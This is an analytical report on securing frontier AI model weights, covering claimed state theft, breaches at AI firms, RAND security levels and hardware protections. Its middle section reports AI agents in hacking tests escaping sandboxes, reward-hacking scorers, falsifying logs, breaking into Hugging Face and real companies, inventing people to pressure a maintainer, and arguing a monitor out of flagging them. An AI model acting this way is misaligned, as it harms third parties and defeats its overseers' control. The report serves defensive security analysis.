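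Some people with good contacts think states have already stolen from AI developers. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had unusual access to insiders. According to Arnold, the report concluded that China probably already has access to important intellectual property, including model weights, through spies and intercepted communications. Neither Arnold nor Gladstone has named a stolen model. The claim may rest on evidence that Gladstone can't share, or it may be inferred from what Chinese intelligence can do elsewhere, and readers can't tell which. It deserves some weight as expert opinion, but it is not a documented case.

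Distillation provides a little evidence that the weights of American models have not been stolen. If Chinese AI companies did distil Claude and other American models through fake accounts, they probably did not have the weights, since with them they could have generated the answers they trained on using their own computers. This doesn't rule out theft by an intelligence agency, which might keep a stolen model to itself because sharing it with several companies could reveal the theft.

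More thefts may yet be discovered. The CIA took about a year to learn of its loss, and Google took 19 months to catch Ding. At that pace, a theft in early 2026 might only now be coming to light, and one in 2023 should have been discovered already. But these delays come only from thefts that someone eventually discovered, so their average understates how long victims take to notice a theft.

Developers also have reasons to keep a theft secret. Disclosing one would embarrass the company and might alarm customers and regulators, and the government might ask it to stay silent during an investigation. OpenAI, for example, decided not to tell the public about the forum break-in. Secrecy should be harder for companies listed on the stock market in the United States, which must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the attorney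 general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026, so if it discloses no theft from now on, that will be somewhat stronger evidence that none has happened, although it can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed.

### Whether ordinary lapses put the weights at risk

The incidents are only limited evidence that a company which can't protect its forum or help desk would also fail to protect its model weights. Most of them involved office systems, suppliers or product code, and a sensible company keeps its weights on separate machines with much tighter access. OpenAI reportedly had this kind of separation in 2023, since the hacker who read its forum did not reach the systems that held the models.

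But outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how far an intruder got. The companies have an interest in being reassuring, and even an honest first account may be wrong. In 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the Chinese hackers had obtained its signing key, but later admitted that it had found no evidence for that explanation.

Lapses matter more when they give an attacker something to use next. By this standard, the loss of customers' email addresses in the Mixpanel breach was minor, although criminals could use them to write convincing fake messages. The TanStack malware and the Hacktron test were more serious because both reached internal code, and the malware also took credentials. OpenAI's AI agents went further in July 2026, when they broke out of a test and read 956 secrets stored on the company's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw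 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Whether an attacker could have reached the weights depends on what separated those systems from the servers that held the weights: whether any of the stolen credentials worked there, who had to approve access, and how much data could leave before an alarm went off. None of the companies has published this for any of the incidents. The Hacktron test, the most detailed of them, ended too early to show whether the weights could be reached.

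RAND argued in 2024 that protecting weights against the full range of attackers would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. The incidents since then fit this view, but most of them would also have happened at a company with excellent protection for its weights and ordinary protection for everything else. They are better evidence about how well developers protect algorithmic insights, because Ding, the forum hacker and Hacktron all reached places where a developer keeps them, and none had a state's resources.

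## AI models that broke out of test environments

People carried out all the break-ins described so far, sometimes with AI's help. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed break-ins or attempted attacks by AI models that they or their partners were testing.

Developers increasingly run models as agents, giving them a goal and tools, such as a command line, and letting them work through many steps without a person approving each one. An agent inside a developer's network often needs real passwords or keys to do its job, so, like the insiders in RAND's study, it starts with access that an outside attacker would have to steal. But a developer may run thousands of agents at once, and each can keep trying for hours. If an agent misbehaves and its sandbox has a gap, it can act as an intruder inside the developer's network.

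Tests of hacking ability are especially risky because the model is told to attack, and little except the sandbox it runs in contains it. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to learn how well it can break into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to break into a practice machine and find a piece of secret text, called the flag. The testers switch off the safeguard classifiers, which would otherwise block the exercise.

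All three incidents happened in tests like this, but the models reached the internet in different ways.

| Who was testing | How the models got online | How the tester found out | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through previously unknown software flaws | An alert on its own network, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Break-ins at Hugging Face and at customers of two other services |
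| Anthropic, using an outside firm's exercises | Through a connection left open by mistake | A search of old test records | Break-ins at three organisations, and a fourth found later |
| AISI | Through a connection allowed on purpose | An alert about unusual outgoing data | None identified |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI described its incident in a technical report in August. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must write a working attack on a software flaw. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some. Both ran without classifiers and with short, generic instructions, whereas the instructions in OpenAI's products encourage a model to stay within bounds.

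The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal service that many sandboxes shared. The agents used this service to leave each other messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

The test includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. It says the agents went into Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, to look for answers.

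*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a slightly different account of the motive. The three investigators, from Redwood Research and the AI evaluation organisation METR, spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face.

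About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, although their written reasoning showed they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the agents whose records they studied had falsified small parts of those records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents first got online through the shared service on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the test but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, staff discovered that the agents had also taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the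 agents got back on the internet the next day.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face. They took passwords and keys and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed another sandbox escape a day before it announced this one. In that case, an unreleased model posted to GitHub.

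The separate alert concerned OpenAI's own network, where on 19 July agents running on another unreleased model gained administrator control of a group of research machines and got credentials for the service that stores the company's secrets. They also set up connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI does not report that any agent reached model weights, though it later locked the research model's weights in restricted storage. But an outside thief could have used openings like these. A cap on outgoing data might still have stopped the weights from leaving, but it would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because break-in commands take up very little data.

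### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports on 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs led to break-ins at three organisations.

The security firm Irregular had built the exercises. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had not limited where it could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have internet access, and neither company knew. The models had their usual safety training, but not the classifiers and monitoring that protect released versions.

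Each case involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour, before the registry removed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
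- An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. It then broke into a third party's system. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

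Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After a longer investigation, it wrote that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now blames the models' recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the open connection.

The evidence for bias comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 case. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of real systems in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about as often as before,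 roughly 45% of the time. It gave up that route only when the researchers stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet.

Anthropic had also cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck.

### The AISI test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which the sandbox worked as designed. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had thought that models trained to behave well would not need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge by permitted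 means. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about a fifth of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

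The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the test. It says open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, but admits it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour.

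AISI could not yet say when the agent in the most serious case understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. But when someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

### Repairs to the tests

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had worked hard on its security that spring but had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms.

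Anthropic paused its hacking tests while it added more layers of protection. A new classifier now monitors each test. If the model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes, and it has unreleased models attack its sandbox software to find weaknesses. Because models also train in environments like these, it paused the riskier training exercises for several weeks.

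It asked outside firms that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices:

1. Cut off the internet by default, and check this before every test.
2. Have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
3. Make sure that the task has a solution.
4. State what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim ("You do not have internet access").
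5. Watch each run live, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

The wording matters because an instruction applies even if a claim about the connection turns out to be false, as it did in Irregular's exercises.

OpenAI cut back its research systems' internet access, put risky tests behind two separate layers of network controls, and expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff are also now expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. This rule may matter more than the expanded monitoring, because staff had already received alerts in June and early July.

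Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of its incidents. The new live classifier reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's arguments that the internet was simulated.

### How later models behave

Anthropic then tested eight models in simulations based on the incidents. One simulation was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Another consisted of ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could finish only by testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

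| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than part of a steady improvement. The sandbox results show a clearer trend.

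Anthropic warns against relying on the exact rates or small differences between models, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only when they wrote, correctly, that the environment was fake, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they thought the target was real.

A third simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on exercises that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that faulty training exercises were one cause of the behaviour. Faulty exercises are also common. Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems in a review that spring.

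### Whether to blame the tests or the defences

The incidents happened partly because of how the tests were set up. The models were told to hack, had no classifiers and, in many runs, could not solve their task by the permitted route. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its programming product could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside the exercise to less than 1% of its original level. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main cases. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how a model with all its safeguards would behave for an ordinary customer.

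But Mythos 5 also tried to leave its sandbox in more than half of the simulated programming and data tasks, so the behaviour occurs outside hacking tests too. An invitation-only programme for defensive security work also lets some customers use the model without classifiers.

The incident is still worrying for weight security even though the safeguards were off, because a developer has to train and test a new model before knowing which safeguards the model needs. The first transformative system would go through this stage too. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

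By its own admission, Anthropic relied on a single layer of defence. AISI gave its agents an open connection and relied largely on their restraint. OpenAI had several defences, including network restrictions, alarms and staff on call, but agents used one shared service to get around their isolation from each other and from the internet. The alarms worked, but people misjudged what they meant. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

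OpenAI reacted slowly. It took 23 days from the alarm on 27 June to the containment on 20 July, with a short interruption while OpenAI rebuilt the service. In that time, a thief who already had access to a 2-terabyte file of model weights could send out nearly all of it, even under a cap of 1 megabyte per second.

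## Controls that protect weights, and how long they take to build

A thief has to reach the weights before sending them anywhere, so most of a developer's controls are meant to limit access to them. These controls have to protect the weights in different places over the model's life. During training, the weights are spread over thousands of chips and change constantly. In storage, they are kept as a finished file, often with many earlier versions. When the developer serves the model to users, copies are held in the memory of chips that may belong to another company.

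Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten of the company's controls, and its February report explains what each is for. They are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targets the company. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The table therefore lists general weaknesses, and Anthropic may have fixed some of them or have others.

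| Control | What it mainly stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Sending the weights out over the network | The limit is too high, or the thief carries out a drive |
| Approval by a second employee | Misuse of a single account | The second employee approves without checking |
| List of permitted software | Malware on employees' computers | The attacker misuses a permitted program |
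| Hardware security keys | Password theft through fake login pages | The attacker takes over a session after login |
| Approved devices only | Logins from the attacker's computer | The attacker controls an employee's laptop |
| Restrictions on cloud storage | Copies outside the protected area | Someone has an exemption or can change the rule |
| Hourly login for powerful accounts | Long use of a stolen session | The attacker needs less than an hour |
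| Network segmentation | Moving from an office system to the weights | A shared service connects the two |
| Central monitoring | Unusual activity that goes unnoticed | Some activity isn't logged, or staff misread an alert |
| Approved network locations only | Use of stolen credentials from outside | The attacker works from inside the network |

### Training and storage

Training software regularly saves the weights so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Each of these checkpoints is another file to protect, and the last few are worth almost as much as the finished model. The simplest control is to keep fewer copies in fewer places. RAND advised developers in 2024 to move all copies of their weights onto a few monitored systems. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), first author of the draft SL5 standard, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops a year later.

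Few employees need direct access to the weights. Researchers can usually prompt a model or start an experiment through an interface that returns results but doesn't let them copy the weights. RAND expects such interfaces from SL3 upward.

For the remaining cases, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule. An employee who wants access to the weights proves their identity with a physical key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve the request when it is made, and the permission later expires automatically. An attacker with a 10% chance of taking over either account would have a 1% chance of taking over both if the chances were independent, but they are not, because one piece of malware can infect both employees. Someone who approves dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them.

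The bigger gap is that the programs that train and serve a model read its weights constantly, and no employee approves each read. An attacker who can change one of these programs doesn't need anyone's approval to access the weights. A developer therefore has to protect its code almost as carefully as the weights.

Anthropic requires digital signatures on all changes to sensitive code and extra reviews for some of them, and it makes a named team responsible for the most important parts. It also verifies signatures when it builds software, the stage at which the SolarWinds attackers inserted their backdoor. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves time, but an attacker might fool an AI reviewer, as Mythos 5's arguments misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

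### Accounts, devices and staff

Several of the ten controls protect against stolen logins. A hardware security key works only with the genuine website's address, so a fake login page gets nothing an attacker can use. But once an employee has logged in, their computer holds a token that keeps the session open, and malware can steal it. If the company accepts tokens only from approved network locations, the attacker can't use a stolen token from their own computer, but they can still work through the employee's infected computer.

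Requiring a new login every hour also helps. It might have interrupted the attackers linked to ShinyHunters, who needed about three hours. It would do less against an attacker whose AI agents can finish in 20 minutes.

Anthropic claims only that its list of permitted software, combined with software that looks for suspicious behaviour, blocks "less sophisticated malware". Programmers are hard to protect this way because they need tools that run whatever code they are given. For example, the TanStack malware reached OpenAI's employees inside a set of programming tools. Network segmentation should keep an infected laptop away from the weights, but it works only if nothing connects the separate parts of the network. OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes through a service that the sandboxes shared.

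Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past the other controls. Anthropic collects security logs in one place, uses software to look for anomalies, and sets up decoys that no honest employee has a reason to touch. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case that shows the limits of monitoring. An employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

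Anthropic found out because of the deletion. An agent that had only copied files might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The company has since added controls that would very likely have kept the permission checks on, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of its sensitive clusters.

The ten controls don't include background vetting, although an employee with legitimate access is one of the hardest attackers to stop. Anthropic says it doesn't protect against "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who decides to steal the model would qualify. The two-person rule makes such a theft harder, but Anthropic says it can't rely on the rule to prevent one.

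Thiergart considers government security clearances too slow for vetting staff at AI companies. Many of the technical staff are not American citizens, and some would be hard to replace. She wants a new system that could clear foreign employees as well. Vetting would still miss people who become disaffected or come under pressure after they have passed.

### Copies on other companies' computers

A popular model runs in many data centres at once, and the weights stay in the chips' memory for as long as the service is on. Anthropic requires cloud companies that host its models to have equivalent protections, including two-person approval, separation from other customers and measures against insiders. But it doesn't control who has physical access to the machines. Each new data centre gives more people that access, and some providers have better security than others.

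Restricting who can use a model may not reduce the number of copies of its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Claude Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation, has the same weights as Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use. The two differ in the classifiers around them. A thief who wants Mythos 5's weights can therefore target any machine that serves Fable 5.

A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a competent espionage team at Amazon, Microsoft or Google could extract weights from a machine in its own data centre without much difficulty, if a senior executive ordered it. Such an order seems unlikely, because it would risk a ruinous scandal at a company that earns money from hosting the model. The weakness is more worrying if the team works for a state that has recruited or coerced a few data centre technicians.

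Jain and colleagues cite demonstrations of how this could work. In one, a device was attached to the connection between a server's main processor and its graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models). It recorded enough traffic to reconstruct a neural network exactly. In another, a neighbouring machine with modified driver software read a GPU's memory while the connection was idle, without interrupting the model. Serving software makes this easier because it stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order.

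### How confidential computing works

A developer can easily encrypt weights in storage and while they travel over a network. The problem is that a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing tries to protect data during use, by having the hardware create a closed environment that even the machine's owner cannot look into. For a model, it would work roughly like this:

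1. The developer sends the weights to the data centre in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. As the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The hardware signs this fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
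4. The developer's key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches approved software.
5. If both are right, it releases the decryption key to the closed environment, where the chip decrypts the weights and runs the model.

With confidential computing, an attacker who copies the storage drives gets only encrypted data, and one who alters the serving software doesn't get the decryption key. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support this and also encrypt data traveling between the main processor and the GPU. It protects particularly well against a dishonest cloud administrator, because the administrator's permissions no longer matter much.

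One known weakness is that the weights are not encrypted in the GPU's own memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would make the model far too slow. Jain and colleagues explain that the chip only controls which software may read that memory. Someone who could probe the memory directly, or bypass the chip's internal software, could still read the weights. Probing is difficult because manufacturers put the memory in the same package as the chip, but a well-funded state laboratory might manage it.

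Attacks on the attestation may be easier. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 and placed it between a server's processor and its memory modules. With it, they extracted secret keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors, which let them fake attestations, including ones that Nvidia's GPU protection relies on. A thief who can do this could get a key server to send the decryption key to a machine the thief controls. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against such physical attacks, but a developer using someone else's data centre has to worry about them.

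Attestation also proves only which software is running, not that it is secure. If the approved serving program has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory, the program will still pass attestation. A dishonest employee who can add a program to the approved list can bypass the check too.

Every machine that handles the weights has to support confidential computing, and a single one that doesn't leaves the weights exposed. This is a problem for companies that run a model on several kinds of chip. Jain and colleagues also cite added delays of about 10–20%. If each request tied up the chips for that much longer, a company with 100,000 chips would need another 10,000 to 20,000 to do the same work. They write that most models currently run without confidential computing.

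Jain and colleagues' own system, CloakLM, is a cheaper stopgap. It shuffles the model's layers and scatters the weights around the GPU's memory, so that someone who copies the memory gets pieces in an unknown order. It also slows unusual transfers. It needs no new hardware and hardly slows the model. But an attacker who takes over the server's operating system can find out where the pieces are, and Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder.

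Products for managing these controls are at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to hardware on an approved list. The standard's public demonstration in September 2026 used made-up attestations and no real chips.

### A module that never gives up the weights

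Banks already have hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that let people use an encryption key without seeing it. Other computers can send a module data to sign or decrypt, but it has no command for handing over the key, and many of these devices erase the key if someone opens the case. In 2024, RAND recommended developing similar hardware for AI, which would take in prompts and return answers but provide no way to request the weights.

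Such a module would have advantages over confidential computing on ordinary servers. Its designers could leave out most of the software that a normal server needs, and with it most of the flaws. Because only text has to pass through, they could also build a limit on outgoing data into the hardware. If a technician removed the module from the data centre, it would erase its contents.

Model weights are harder to seal in a box than an encryption key, which is only a few hundred or thousand bits long and needs little computing power. A model with 3 trillion weights needs about 42 top-end chips at full precision, so the box would have to be the size of several servers, with power and cooling to match. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, and a technician can't simply open the box to replace one. Training is even harder to protect, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly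 and all of them would have to be inside the protected area.

A module that outputs only text would also hide the model's internal calculations, which researchers need to read for many methods of understanding or testing it. The designers could add an interface for this, but each addition gives an attacker another possible way in. The module also wouldn't prevent distillation, which trains a copy using only the model's answers.

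*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective projects, which were mostly things that people can write or organise, such as incident response plans and better specifications for simulated attacks. The paper refers to "implementing" confidential computing but "designing and building" a weight module, which reflects how ready each is, since developers can already buy confidential computing, at least for some chips, while the weight module is still a proposal.

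Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, the firm that built the exercises in which Claude attacked real companies. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, including those on simulated attacks and audits. This is a reason for some caution about the high ranking of such services, but for less caution about the hardware, which Irregular doesn't sell.

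### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

RAND's most urgent recommendations in 2024 relied on existing technology. RAND told developers to centralise the weights, cut the number of people with access, harden the interfaces, set up insider-threat programmes, and hire outside experts to simulate realistic attacks. It also recommended confidential computing as it became available. A company that did all this thoroughly would meet most of SL3's requirements. The work is expensive and unpopular with engineers, but other industries have done most of it.

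SL4 is harder because the attackers are states, so a company has to start defending against the nine attack routes that only states can use, such as planting employees. An AI company can buy better locks and software, but it has little experience catching trained foreign agents and can't legally do much of what a government does to find them.

RAND listed several multi-year projects that developers should begin at once to defend against the most capable attackers. They included hardware modules for weights, physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, and completely isolated networks for training and research. Some of these exist on a small scale. Governments, for example, have run isolated networks for decades, but not with the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier developer uses, or for staff who install new software every day.

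Thiergart and Phil Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people trying to close this gap. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart listed basic questions that remained open: what a much simpler set of training software would look like, how to contain an AI model that acts as an insider, and whether a company could still serve a model to customers at SL5. She also thought that the United States had no time to move the manufacture of all the necessary parts home, so the design would have to work with components that the developer can't fully trust.

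The task force's 2026 draft standard addresses some of this, most concretely with its single-building enclave and its hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data. A published standard lets chip makers, cloud companies and developers start building to the same plan. But this one is still a draft, and someone still has to design, manufacture and test the controls it describes.

### How long it would take

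The available estimates come from a handful of people, and they answer slightly different questions.

| Who | When | Estimate | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, citing RAND's work | February 2024 | Some research for SL5 could take up to five years | Early 2029 |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Many years for protection against states | None given |
| Thiergart, the task force's goal | May 2025 | Make SL5 possible within three years | May 2028 |
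| Thiergart, what she thinks is needed | May 2025 | Build the infrastructure in one to two years | May 2026 to May 2027 |

Ladish's five-year figure is the best known, but he was unsure of it. Thiergart's three years was a target for giving companies the option of SL5, which they would then still have to install. She reached her shorter figure by working backwards from her view that AI with human-level intelligence might be less than two years away, rather than by forecasting. She reckoned the effort was "about three years late".

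Hardware controls will probably take the longest to build. A new chip usually takes two or three years to go from design to mass production, and if engineers discover a serious flaw in the first version, they may have to repeat much of that process. Developers also can't use a software update to add a sealed module to an existing data centre. A company that ordered the hardware only after training a transformative model would have to protect the model in other ways for years.

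AI could shorten the time these controls take to build. Models already write much of the leading developers' code, and they could help find flaws, simplify software and check designs. Gekker and colleagues rank research on using AI to write more secure code fifth for importance, just below confidential computing. But AI would speed up software work more than construction or chip manufacture, and it helps attackers in the meantime.

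Cost estimates are even rougher. Ladish guessed a third of a company's budget. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had planned for. A share of employees isn't directly comparable to a share of budget, especially since SL5 would involve spending a lot on hardware and buildings.

Thiergart doubts that companies can reach SL5 without the government. She suggests rewarding those that invest in security, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue more broadly that the federal government must treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions.

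### What researchers would give up

Some controls delay researchers by minutes at a time. If a company's staff made 200 requests a day for access to weights and each took 15 minutes to approve, they would spend a total of 50 hours a day waiting. Better interfaces can remove the need for most of those requests, so a company that invests in them may get more security and lose little speed.

Isolated networks are much more burdensome. Researchers constantly download code, papers and data, and on a network with no outside connection, someone has to inspect each item and carry it in. This makes it tempting to add an exception, as OpenAI did for its sandboxes. Anthropic has said it may eventually have to keep its weights on isolated networks, and describes its limits on outgoing data as a way to prepare.

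Dividing up knowledge might be the most disruptive control. Secret government programmes tell each person only what they need for their own task. Thiergart thinks AI companies could not bear the loss of productivity. She also doubts many employees would agree to live next to a data centre in the desert, where a developer could protect them and the weights together.

A developer could limit these drawbacks by applying the strictest rules to only one model at one site. A few hundred people might work there on a system that automates AI research, while everyone else continued as before with weaker models. The developer would have to build the site before it had such a system, and keep the system's weights out of its commercial products. It would also have to accept slower progress on its most important project when it would be most worried about being overtaken.

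## How secure the leading developers are, and what holds them back

No frontier developer publishes enough about its controls for outsiders to judge how well they work. The best recent evidence is a *Financial Times* article of 4 December 2026, which reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A company at that level can probably stop a criminal syndicate but not a state.

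### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

Both Faisal and Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, report that the newspaper got the rating from two people who knew the results. The newspaper also quoted two former American officials by name. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House's National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this was well below what a company needs to defend itself against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the dangers of AI. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her as saying they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

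Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the article, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Anthropic has a point, because an outside reviewer can't see who has access to the weights, how tightly outgoing data is limited, or how quickly staff respond to alarms. But the reviewer could miss a serious gap as easily as a good defence, so the true level of security might be lower or higher than the reviewer's estimate.

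Anthropic's public statements also support the rating. RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop insiders, but Anthropic excludes "sophisticated" insiders from the threats it claims to stop, and it defines the term broadly enough to cover an ordinary engineer. Anthropic therefore does not claim to fully meet RAND's definition of SL3.

OpenAI has published less that outsiders could check. The most informative public test of its defences is Hacktron's break-in, which CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The speed of the break-in counts against an SL3 rating, but the researchers did not show that they could reach the model weights, and RAND's levels are about the security of those weights.

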